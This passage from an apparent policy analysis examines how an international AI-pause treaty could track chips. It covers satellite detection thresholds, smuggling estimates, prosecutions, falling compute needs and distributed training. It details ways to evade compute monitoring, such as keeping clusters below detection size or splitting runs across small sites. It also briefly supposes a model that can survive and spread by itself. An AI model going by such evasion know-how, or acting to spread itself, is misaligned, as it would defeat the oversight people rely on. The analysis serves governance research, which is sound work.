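The limit is very rough. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, about a quarter of Nvidia's computing capacity belongs to owners for whom no full breakdown exists, including dozens of small cloud companies. The ownership figures also leave out Nvidia's own inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April correction to the "Other" category, which had included around a million H100-equivalents that did not exist because the group had not subtracted Oracle's chips. A government with access to Nvidia's order books would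 get a more accurate limit, but for now the likely errors in the totals are as large as the stock that might be hidden.

### What is visible at each size

Investigators can also search for the buildings that house the chips by looking for large power supplies and cooling equipment. They don't need to know who designed the chips inside, because any chip, whether a GPU, a TPU or a new design, turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat.

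The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's figures on power and cooling with Scher and colleagues' estimates of training time.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider might notice | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Substations, large transmission lines, a lot of heat | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment too big for the building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
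| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 117 days |

The power figures assume one kilowatt per H100. Epoch AI estimates 1,472 watts, including each chip's share of the server and network equipment, so real H100 sites would draw more power and be somewhat easier to spot.

A site with 100,000 H100s needs a power line like those serving aluminium smelters, and such lines are visible even in public satellite images. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that none has become a data centre.

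A data centre with 10,000 H100s can fit in a building of around 2,000 square metres, but its cooling equipment makes it recognisable. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers next to a small building is unusual. The electricity demand is less distinctive, because paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw 10 MW around the clock. Still, there are few enough candidates to check. The researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, though they thought this was probably an undercount.

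The list of sites to check gets much longer if the search includes clusters of 1,000 H100s, which draw roughly 1 MW. Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres use at least that much power. So do many hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses, and their air-cooled chillers look the same from above as those at data centres.

A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a twelve-metre shipping container. It needs only the kind of packaged air-conditioning unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings, and millions of American businesses each use as much electricity. Aircraft and drones can take closer pictures than satellites, but these don't help if there is nothing distinctive to see. Noise and vibration sensors have to be near the building, so they are mainly useful for checking a site that is already under suspicion.

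### The evidence for the 10,000-chip limit

The claim that satellites can find sites down to about 10,000 H100s rests mainly on one piece of open research. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in images taken from above. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in its sample with more than 10 MW of power capacity and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

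Four sites are too few to say much about small data centres. A classifier that could find half of them would still miss all four one time in sixteen. The largest site missed by the classifier tested had 3.2 MW, so the true detection limit might be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

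A search for undeclared chips would also produce false alarms. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would leave inspectors almost 6,000 addresses to check. A government could manage that in its own country, but foreign inspectors would need permission for each visit.

These results also assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100s from a determined search, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Intelligence agencies presumably know more about what concealment can achieve, but they don't publish it.

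### More efficient chips are harder to see

Physical detection works on any design, but it works less well on efficient ones. By Epoch AI's estimates, a Blackwell B200 uses 2,080 watts with its share of the surrounding equipment, and 100,000 Blackwells have the computing capacity of about 250,000 H100s. So each H100-equivalent needs

2,080 ÷ 2.5 = 832 watts

instead of 1,472. A site with the capacity of 10,000 H100s would draw 14.7 MW if it used H100s and 8.3 MW if it used Blackwells, which is already below the size at which Clymer's classifier was reliable. If the next two generations improved by the same proportion, the figure would fall to 2.7 MW, less than the largest site the classifier missed.

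New chips therefore weaken a tracking scheme even when the regulator knows all about them, because more efficient chips are harder to find. Blackwells with the combined computing power of 10,000 H100s, for example, are harder to locate than the H100s would be. A treaty that caught every chip made after it began would largely stop this trend, since any hidden chips would date from before the treaty and would never become more efficient. The longer governments wait to start, the more efficient those hidden chips will be, and the harder they will be to find.

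The same capacity built with less efficient 28 nm chips would use roughly 100 MW, so a country that made its own chips in an old or covert fab would have much more trouble hiding the data centre.

### How many chips have gone missing so far

Smuggling to China is the best evidence of how many chips a poor tracking system can lose. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled there through 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly a third of China's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

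The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduces that total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scales up the result to cover smuggling that nobody noticed. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by their likely sales, and adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000.

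Agreement between the two is encouraging, but both depend heavily on guesses. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases did arrive. The total would be 600,000 if those cases are a quarter of all smuggling, 1.5 million if they are a tenth, and below 190,000 if they are 80%. Epoch AI considers all three shares plausible and settles on about a quarter, partly by analogy with how often authorities detect tax evasion.

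Other estimates fall in a similar range. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. American officials believe that at least 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way.

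### What the prosecutions show

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions. Some have pleaded guilty, but many of the allegations have not yet been tested at trial.

In the largest case, prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 over $2.5 billion of server sales to a buyer in Southeast Asia. The men had worked for Supermicro, an American server maker, which is not a defendant. Prosecutors allege that more than $510 million of the equipment went on to China, according to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*.

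In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team visited the buyer and counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say these were dummies and that the real machines had already gone to China. The indictment also describes a recording from that December in which Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker, and others used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers the day before a Commerce Department inspection. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large.

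The other cases are smaller:

- In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with sending hundreds of GPUs to China through a front company called Janford Realtor, as described by Maruccia, in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. Prosecutors say it never completed a property deal.
- On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a smuggling network based in the United States. Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China on the same day, and The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that his announcement overshadowed the case. Prosecutors in Houston allege that workers at an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN".
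- In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, 74 of which had allegedly entered China.
- In October 2026 the FBI and other agencies arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, over more than $300 million of servers that he allegedly sent through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

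A registry would have listed most of these chips, because the makers generally knew their first customer, but it would have lost track of them when that customer passed them on. The Supermicro case also shows that counting boxes and reading labels is a weak check, because labels can be moved with a hair dryer. A signed reply from the chip itself, of the kind used for location verification, is much harder to transfer to another machine.

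Comparing chip sales with the buyer's data-centre capacity might have exposed some of the diversions earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the Supermicro sales covered about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. By Epoch's power figures, the chips would need around 140 MW. American officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer, a company in Bangkok, lacked the data-centre space for so many servers, since all of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was no red flag. That may be a reasonable answer from a seller, but a treaty inspector would want to see the data centre where the chips were supposed to be installed.

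Epoch AI also discusses Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's check of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. A registry is meant to find discrepancies like this, but the gap doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

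These losses happened under export rules that rarely required anyone to account for a chip after its sale, so far fewer chips should go missing under a proper registry. But even if losses were 90% lower than Epoch AI's central estimate, 66,000 H100-equivalents would be missing, which is far too many for a halt.

### Declaring and moving the existing stock

The most detailed plan for bringing in existing chips is Article V of Scher and colleagues' treaty, which sets the 120-day deadline for moving clusters above sixteen H100s into declared facilities. By the same deadline, each member would have to submit a register of these clusters, listing the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and the links between them. Members would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The treaty's technical body would have to approve each move.

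Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, once inspectors had installed cameras and other equipment. Owners of small clusters would usually have to move their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could offer to buy the chips or subsidise the electricity. Even smaller collections could stay outside these facilities as long as nobody combined them into a larger cluster or moved them to avoid monitoring.

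Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few buildings, so most of it could be registered quickly, but small clusters would take longer. In the plan's appendix, Scher and colleagues expect to register clusters with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents on the first day, those with 1,000 by day 10, those with 100 by day 100, and those with 16 only in the second year, well past the 120-day deadline.

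If everything went to plan, inspectors would reach a cluster of up to about 10,000 chips just before its owner could finish a forbidden run, based on the training times given earlier. This timetable leaves almost no margin for delay, and a cluster that stayed hidden for an extra month could do a lot more training.

### From 10,000 chips down to sixteen

The treaty's limit is 16 H100s, which fit in two servers and use about 24 kilowatts. Satellites become reliable only at 625 times that size, so other methods have to cover the range in between. Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be at different sizes. The ratings are their own judgements, since nobody has tried such a search.

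| Method | A government searching its own territory | Other governments checking the result |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful down to 10,000, some help at 1,000 | The same |
| Sales records | Very useful down to 1,000, some help down to 16 | Very useful down to 16 |
| Inspections | Very useful down to 100, some help at 16 | The same |
| Whistleblowers | Some help at every size | Very useful down to 16 |
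| Payments to owners | Most useful at 100 and below | Some help at every size |

**Sales records** are probably the best starting point. Nvidia, AMD, Huawei, chip start-ups and server makers such as Dell and Lenovo know who bought their products over the past few years, so officials could use sales records to trace chips of every design. They could compare each buyer's purchases with its declared chips and investigate the differences. Records are much less helpful for chips that have changed hands informally. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, so investigators would have to watch the black market and infiltrate smuggling networks.

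**Inspections** can confirm whether a building holds AI servers once inspectors have an address, because a room full of them is obvious to anyone inside. Without a lead, inspections are a slow way to search, because so many buildings could hold 100 H100s.

**Whistleblowers** can report a site that leaves no visible trace, but small projects have fewer people who might talk. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 200 staff would then have a 98% chance of being reported within the year, while a project with five would have a 10% chance. Scher and colleagues argue that reports would be more common than usual, since governments would adopt such a treaty only if many people were already frightened of AI.

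Together these methods look good enough to find chips held by private owners. Even sixteen H100s cost enough that the owner is usually a business or a university with accounts, suppliers and employees. A government could demand the records, pay for the chips and prosecute anyone who lied. It would miss some small clusters, though most owners of small clusters would have little reason to risk hiding them.

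A government hiding its own chips is harder to catch, because it controls the sales records, the local inspectors and the conditions under which its employees might speak. Scher and colleagues accept that consolidation may not provide enough assurance in that case, so they rely on foreign intelligence and on challenge inspections, in which one member country demands access to a suspicious site in another. Military sites would be the hardest to get access to. Scher and colleagues think large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, but Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. As a remedy, Scher and colleagues propose that governments locate clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before any treaty is in force.

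The remaining uncertainty matters more if the treaty sets a low limit. Two other proposals, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, would forbid only training runs above 10^27 FLOP. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach that, and satellites would have a good chance of finding a cluster large enough to do it much faster. The same cluster of 10,000 would reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, and a government could break that limit within four months using chips housed in a single shipping container. A high limit is therefore far easier to enforce, but it is useful only while dangerous models need that much computing, and they may come to need much less.

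## When less computing power is enough

Tracking could fail even if inspectors had found every AI chip in the world and could see what each large cluster was doing. A developer who learned to train a dangerous model on very few chips would no longer need a large cluster.

Scher and colleagues chose their limit of sixteen H100s for unmonitored clusters to fit their training thresholds, 10^22 FLOP for approval and 10^24 for a ban. At 8-bit precision an H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second, and they assume that a developer gets half of that in practice:

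16 × 1,980 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second

At that rate, 10^22 FLOP takes 7.3 days and 10^24 takes two years. Scher and colleagues call the longer run "somewhat impractical", so the limit makes a run of that size harder but doesn't prevent it.

Tracking GPUs gives less protection against people who improve an existing model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The treaty would allow no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on such models. The owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could exceed that limit after 73 days.

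### How quickly the requirement falls

Researchers keep finding better network designs, training data and training procedures, so a later model can match an earlier one with less computing power. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years it would fall by a factor of 3^4 = 81, so a result that takes sixteen H100s two years today would take the same chips nine days.

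Other estimates are much faster. Barnett cites a range from 3 to 60 times a year, and the table works through four rates.

| Yearly reduction | Today's two-year result, four years from now | Time until that result takes 90 days | Time until a 10^27 FLOP result needs only 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 days | 23 months | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 14 hours | 14 months | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 16 minutes | 9 months | 2.5 years |
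| 60 times | 5 seconds | 6 months | 1.7 years |

The five-second figure isn't credible. The estimates differ mostly because they measure different things. The threefold figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. A later estimate of about sixfold uses scores on many benchmarks, so it also counts training that improves a model's problem solving without much improving its text prediction.

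The range from 16 to 60 is Aaron Scher's estimate for catching up. It compares the first model to reach a score with the later models that matched it using the least computing power. The later developers knew the result was possible, could copy published methods and could train on the stronger model's answers.

The relevant rate therefore depends on whether anyone has already built the dangerous model. A secret project catching up to an existing model might progress at something like the faster rates. If no one has built it yet, the slower rates seem a better guide. A treaty's limits would stay effective for longer if they came into force before anyone trained a dangerous model.

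Even the threefold rate may overstate how fast a small secret project would progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, 2025) found that many of the past gains grew with the size of the training run, and that progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed. Finding better methods also takes a lot of computing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Taking large clusters away from researchers would presumably slow their discoveries.

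Progress at any of these rates would force the treaty's limits down. After four years at the threefold rate, an approved run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as a run of about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today. To keep the two-year barrier for unmonitored clusters, officials would have to lower the limit from sixteen H100s to a fifth of one. A single RTX 4090 gaming card would exceed that limit, since it has about a third of an H100's total processing performance (TPP).

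Better chips make the same computing capacity cheaper and harder to find, although the number of operations needed stays the same. If prices fell by 30% a year, the capacity of sixteen H100s would cost about $120,000 after four years instead of $500,000. The treaty's limit would still apply, but many more people could afford a cluster of that size. If the number of operations needed for a given result also fell by a factor of three each year, the cost of that result would fall by a factor of more than four each year.

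### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, criticised regulating AI models by how much computation was used to train them. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order required reports above 10^26. She argued that nobody had properly justified these thresholds and that training computation is an unreliable guide to what a model can do.

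One of Hooker's examples was Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that much smaller models, such as Llama 3 8B, soon outperformed. Going by their published sizes and training data, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama 3 8B about 7 × 10^23. The treaty's ceiling would have banned Falcon but allowed the stronger Llama model. Hooker also pointed out that developers can improve a finished model with little or no further training, for example by giving it tools or letting it reason for longer. She recommended combining thresholds that move as the field changes with other measures of risk.

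Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends thresholds, but only as a first filter. Officials can easily estimate how much computing a run will use before it starts, then examine the models above the line more closely. Scher and colleagues would also rather limit capabilities directly, but they say no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They expect the approved runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to serve as a warning system. Inspectors could test those models and lower the thresholds if the models were getting more capable.

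These replies work well for laws like the EU's, where a badly placed threshold means some unnecessary paperwork or a late review. They are weaker for a halt, because a dangerous model trained below the threshold would defeat the halt. The published proposals also support Hooker's complaint that the numbers are arbitrary. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25 FLOP, while Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10^24 and Miotti and Aguirre propose 10^27. The moving thresholds that Hooker recommends would still require knowing where the chips are.

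### Training across many small sites

A secret training run doesn't have to fit in one cluster. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways to spread it out. In distributed training, a developer links several clusters, while in decentralised training, many people contribute their own machines. Either could allow "compute structuring", splitting a run so that each part stays below a reporting limit, much as money launderers split deposits.

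Training one model across several sites is difficult because the sites have to exchange so much data. In the usual method, each site trains a full copy of the model on different text. After each step, the sites average their proposed changes to the parameters to keep the copies identical, so each site has to send and receive about as many numbers as the model has parameters.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. At 32 bits per number, each exchange of updates between computers would take about eight days. The full training run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take more than 5,000 years.

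Researchers have found several ways to send less:

- With a method called DiLoCo, each site takes up to 500 steps alone before the sites combine their changes.
- The sites can round each number to 8 or 4 bits.
- They can send only the largest changes and save the rest for later.
- They can keep training while the data is in transit.
- They can split the model itself, so that each machine holds a few layers and passes on intermediate results. No machine then needs enough memory for the whole model.

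If the first three savings multiplied, taking 500 steps between exchanges would cut the 5,000 years to about eleven, using 4-bit numbers would cut that to 16 months, and sending only a quarter of the numbers would cut it to four months. Epoch AI warns that many of these methods are untested at scale or in combination. The methods also make training less efficient. Going from one site to eight with DiLoCo wastes about a third of the computing, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single cluster.

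The largest public runs are still small by frontier standards. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections, with results close to those of similar models from conventional clusters. Training a model that size on a trillion tokens, the amount used for INTELLECT-1, would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. A reported run with 107 billion parameters is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers only partially trained the model, and they imitated a slow network by restricting the links between their machines (Clark 2025, *Import AI 418*).

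At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about 1,000 times less computing power than frontier models such as Grok 4. The computing power used in decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, so the gap would close in roughly five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects will get enough chips to catch up this decade.

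That is reassuring for a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but much less so for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which is less than twice the largest run in Epoch AI's comparison. By Epoch AI's figures, the biggest decentralised network active at the time could have done that much computation in about thirteen days.

### Countermeasures

Scher and colleagues' treaty already forbids such a network of small sites, but one would be hard to find. An owner could keep each site below the limit of sixteen H100s and, if inspectors found a site, deny that it was part of a network.

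MIRI, the institute that published the treaty, has expanded the treaty's definition for this reason. The definition now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the total on sixteen H100s. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a MIRI paper, announces the change.

Nvidia's H20 shows why memory matters. The original definition allowed 107 H20s at an unmonitored site. At 96 gigabytes each, they would have had about 10,300 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model of about 640 billion parameters without splitting it up. Under the memory limit, the site could have only 13 H20s, enough for about 78 billion parameters.

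MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. The exact numbers may be wrong, because they come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

Memory limits work best alongside other ways of finding a network. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) also recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing and forensic accounting. Barnett suggests internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, though a competent group might disguise them. Challenge inspections could also help, because evidence at one site might lead inspectors to the others.

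MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret, since technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites. That is convincing for a frontier-scale run, but a smaller run would need far fewer sites. A hundred sites with sixteen H100s each would pass 10^24 FLOP in about a week, or in around eighteen days allowing for DiLoCo's lower efficiency. The chips would cost about $50 million, and a few dozen people could probably run the sites. The better defence against such a project is to prevent 1,600 H100s from going missing.

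A high cap has a similar problem, because a large run could be split across smaller data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run on 100,000 H100s spread over twenty data centres with 5,000 each. Each data centre would be too small for satellites to find reliably.

Ansari describes the strongest sceptical position, which is Milton Mueller's. Mueller argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computers. This goes too far as long as frontier training needs enormous numbers of specialised chips. At the end of 2025, five leading developers were each using the equivalent of 0.6 to 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. But Mueller's argument gets stronger as training needs fewer chips, and Ansari thinks frontier training could become harder to detect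 physically within a decade.

### Gaming cards and ordinary processors

Consumer hardware is the hardest to track, because people buy tens of millions of graphics cards a year and nobody records where they go. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs and ordinary processors (CPUs) out of their analysis.

*Agora* (2026) reports the best evidence so far that such hardware can train a language model. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, mostly using consumer GPUs connected over the internet, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. They joined and left as they liked, and none ever held the whole model. The system was 63% as efficient as a conventional cluster of H100s, and the model it produced was nearly as good.

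The run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, so the treaty would have required approval for it. It is impressive that the experiment worked at all, but it was small. Averaged over the 40 days, the 330 contributors together did about as much work as eight H100s would at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume.

An RTX 4090 is about a sixth as fast as an H100 at the precision normally used for training. A larger group with a thousand of them, and *Agora*'s loss of efficiency, would need nearly four months to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the launch price of $1,600 each, the cards would cost $1.6 million. The organisers would still have to recruit a thousand owners or buy the cards without attracting attention, and an open project would be easy to find because it would have to advertise.

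CPUs are far slower than GPUs for training large AI models. Suppose a desktop processor can do at most a trillion useful operations a second and averages half that during training. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in ninety days would take about 260,000 of them, compared with 130 H100s. In 2019 a research group trained one kind of neural network 3.5 times as fast on a 44-core CPU as on an Nvidia V100, by calculating only the small part of the network likely to respond to each input. The speedup depends on most of the network staying inactive, and the method has not been widely adopted for large language models.

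If the computing requirement fell by a factor of 81, about 3,200 desktop processors could do the work of 260,000, and thirteen gaming cards could do the work of a thousand. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether governments could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would not be morally desirable. They would rather stop the requirement from falling that far.

### Running a model takes far fewer chips

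Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a few GPUs can run the finished model. Training has to process trillions of tokens in a few months, while a single user needs only thousands or millions, and each token takes about a third as many operations as in training. Running the model also takes much less memory than training it.

AI companies use huge clusters to run their models because they have many customers. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to running models, for around a billion users. Someone running a single copy mainly needs enough memory to hold it. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Even the stricter treaty would therefore let people run these models without monitoring.

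This is acceptable to Scher and colleagues because they don't think today's models are dangerous enough to need such controls. It would become a serious problem if somebody trained a model that was dangerous enough. Barnett includes in this category models that could cause a catastrophe directly, help build one that would, or be modified to do either. Once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor small clusters as well as large ones, and check what people were using them for.

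Deleting the model would not solve the problem either. Developers make many copies during training, and Barnett knows of no way to prove to a rival government that none are left. If someone published the model, stopping people from running it could be practically impossible. Large clusters would still matter for uses that need thousands of copies or very long reasoning, so monitoring those clusters could limit some of the harm.

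Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI, and rates how reversible each one is. He considers five almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new methods that need much less computing power, the development of a dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can survive and spread by itself. He rates failures to track chips as easier to reverse. Losing track of old or new chips would be difficult to reverse, and a failure of the monitoring equipment would be reversible.

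### Limits on research

Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on AI research if they wanted restraint to last more than a few months. Capability depends on both the amount of computing power and how well developers use it, so a treaty that limits only the amount will gradually stop working.

Scher and colleagues add that progress may come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to almost two years of average progress. Inspectors might get little warning of another discovery like that. A completely different approach to AI might need so little computing that the chip limits wouldn't apply to it.

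Their treaty would therefore ban some research into more efficient general-purpose training, decentralised training and better AI chips, and monitor the rest. Approved training runs could use only methods on an official list, but research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

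An exporter trying to stay ahead of a rival needs such limits much less. If both countries learn the same new method, the one with more chips can still do more with it.

The objections are serious, and Scher and colleagues accept several, calling restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". Such restrictions may also be unconstitutional in the United States. Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a rule violates free speech.

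The line between permitted and forbidden work would be hard to draw. A researcher who finds a way to train a medical model with less computing power may have found a way to do the same for any model. Officials could classify the discovery afterwards, but by then the researcher and their colleagues would know about it.

Verification is probably the biggest weakness. A large secret programme would need to recruit well-known researchers, and others might notice when they stopped publishing. A few researchers working on a new idea with ordinary computers would leave much less evidence. Governments that refuse to open military data centres may also refuse to open classified research programmes, and researchers could move to countries outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite US export controls on encryption as a precedent, but strong encryption software spread around the world in the 1990s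 despite those controls.

Imperfect limits could still help. Most researchers want a legal job, funding and the chance to publish, so a ban would slow the field even if some people ignored it. A result that takes sixteen H100s two years today would take them nine days four years from now if the computing power needed kept falling threefold a year. If it fell only 1.5-fold a year, the same result would take about five months.

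Barnett expects restrictions on researchers to become far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. Inspectors would then have to look for forbidden research in the everyday use of existing models, some of it on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.
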